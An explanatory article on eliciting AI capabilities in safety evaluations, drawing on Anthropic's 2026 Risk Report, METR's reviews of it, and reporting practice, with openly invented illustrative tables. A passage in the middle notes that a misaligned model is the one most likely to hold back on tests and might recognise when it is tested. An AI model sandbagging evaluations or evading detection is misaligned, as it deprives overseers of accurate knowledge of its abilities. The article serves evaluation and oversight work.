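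A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't do much harm, because it doesn't try to, or because safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes all three arguments about the risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, causes a catastrophe. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without getting caught. It later addresses how likely severe misalignment is and how well Anthropic could contain it.

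METR's staff reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as their best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

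A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this leaves dependent on elicitation. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model is capable of causing it, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. Suppose also that the evidence supports only loose estimates for the last two conditions, a 30% chance that a capable model would try and a 50% chance that it would get past the safeguards.

| Chance that the model is capable | Chance that it tries | Chance that safeguards fail | Overall risk |
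|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as the tests suggest | 30% | 50% | 0.15% |
| 20%, if the tests missed much of its ability | 30% | 50% | 3% |
| 20%, but with strong evidence on the other two | 1% | 1% | 0.002% |

In the first two rows, an error in the capability estimate makes the overall risk 20 times higher. In the third row, the same error hardly matters, because two other barriers remain. So the less evidence a developer can give that its model is aligned and its safeguards work, the better its elicitation has to be.

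The three estimates are also not independent, because a misaligned model is the most likely to hold back on the tests. The argument from limited capability therefore depends on some of the good behavior that the reviewers did not think Anthropic had established. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, listing as limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than it believes.

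Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without running new tests of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

For a second review, published on November 5, Anthropic gave METR much more information, including extensive non-public data. The terms also allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.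 An argument that depends on a model staying below a threshold gets weaker as models approach it, because an elicitation error of a few points can then change which side a model appears to be on.

The August report also revised Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so a statement that a model is "below the threshold" needs the policy's date as well as the score.

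### What a report should contain

Readers can interpret an elicited score only if the report describes how evaluators searched for the prompt and settings that produced it. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the score is from the first attempt or the best of a hundred. The International Network recommends that evaluators record every change they make to a prompt or setting, the reason for the change and its effect, including for versions they discard.

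The report should also explain how the evaluator split the data. As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It describes tuning and scoring on the same questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. These proportions work badly for small benchmarks. A quarter of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions is about 50, and a score of 77% on that many has a standard error of 6 points, twice that of the full set. The network says the number of questions usually matters more than the percentage. For a small benchmark, it may be better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for the final score.

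Scores can also depend on important details other than the prompt, such as the hosting company and the programming interface. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different hosting companies and got different scores for the same model. Some hosts cut answers short, and one ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same result. MiniMax reported that one of its models scored 23 points higher on TAU-bench through the company's own programming interface than through the standard one. That is nearly as much as OpenAI's post-training added to GPT-4 in METR's experiment, though on a different test.

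The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. Anthropic points out that if a test environment has a strict memory limit, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, uses a system that allows such spikes. Two evaluators could therefore get different scores with the same model, prompt and scaffold.

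The invented report below is for Birch, one of the two models in the opening example. The evaluator tried three prompts on 400 tuning questions, then ran the default prompt and the best of the three on 600 new questions.

| Detail | Entry for Birch |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Version of October 2, through the developer's own interface, with safeguards on |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, one attempt per question |
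| Default score | 64% ± 4, with a one-line instruction |
| Elicited score | 80% ± 3, with five solved examples |
| Prompts tried | Three, all printed in an appendix with their tuning scores |
| Data | 400 questions for tuning, 600 others for the final scores, no overlap |
| Budget | 2,400 answers, $60 and one day of staff time |
| Tools and scaffold | None |
| Further training | None |
| Grading | Script that compares final answers, checked by hand on 100 replies |
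| Failures | No refusals, 1% of answers cut off at the token limit |

The evaluation took 2,400 answers, 1,200 for three prompts on 400 questions and 1,200 for two prompts on 600 questions. A company that plans to write its own prompts can see from this entry that a day's work raised the score by 16 points. A reader worried about misuse can see that the evaluator tried only three prompts, gave the model no tools and didn't train it further, so the 80% score is a weak guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.
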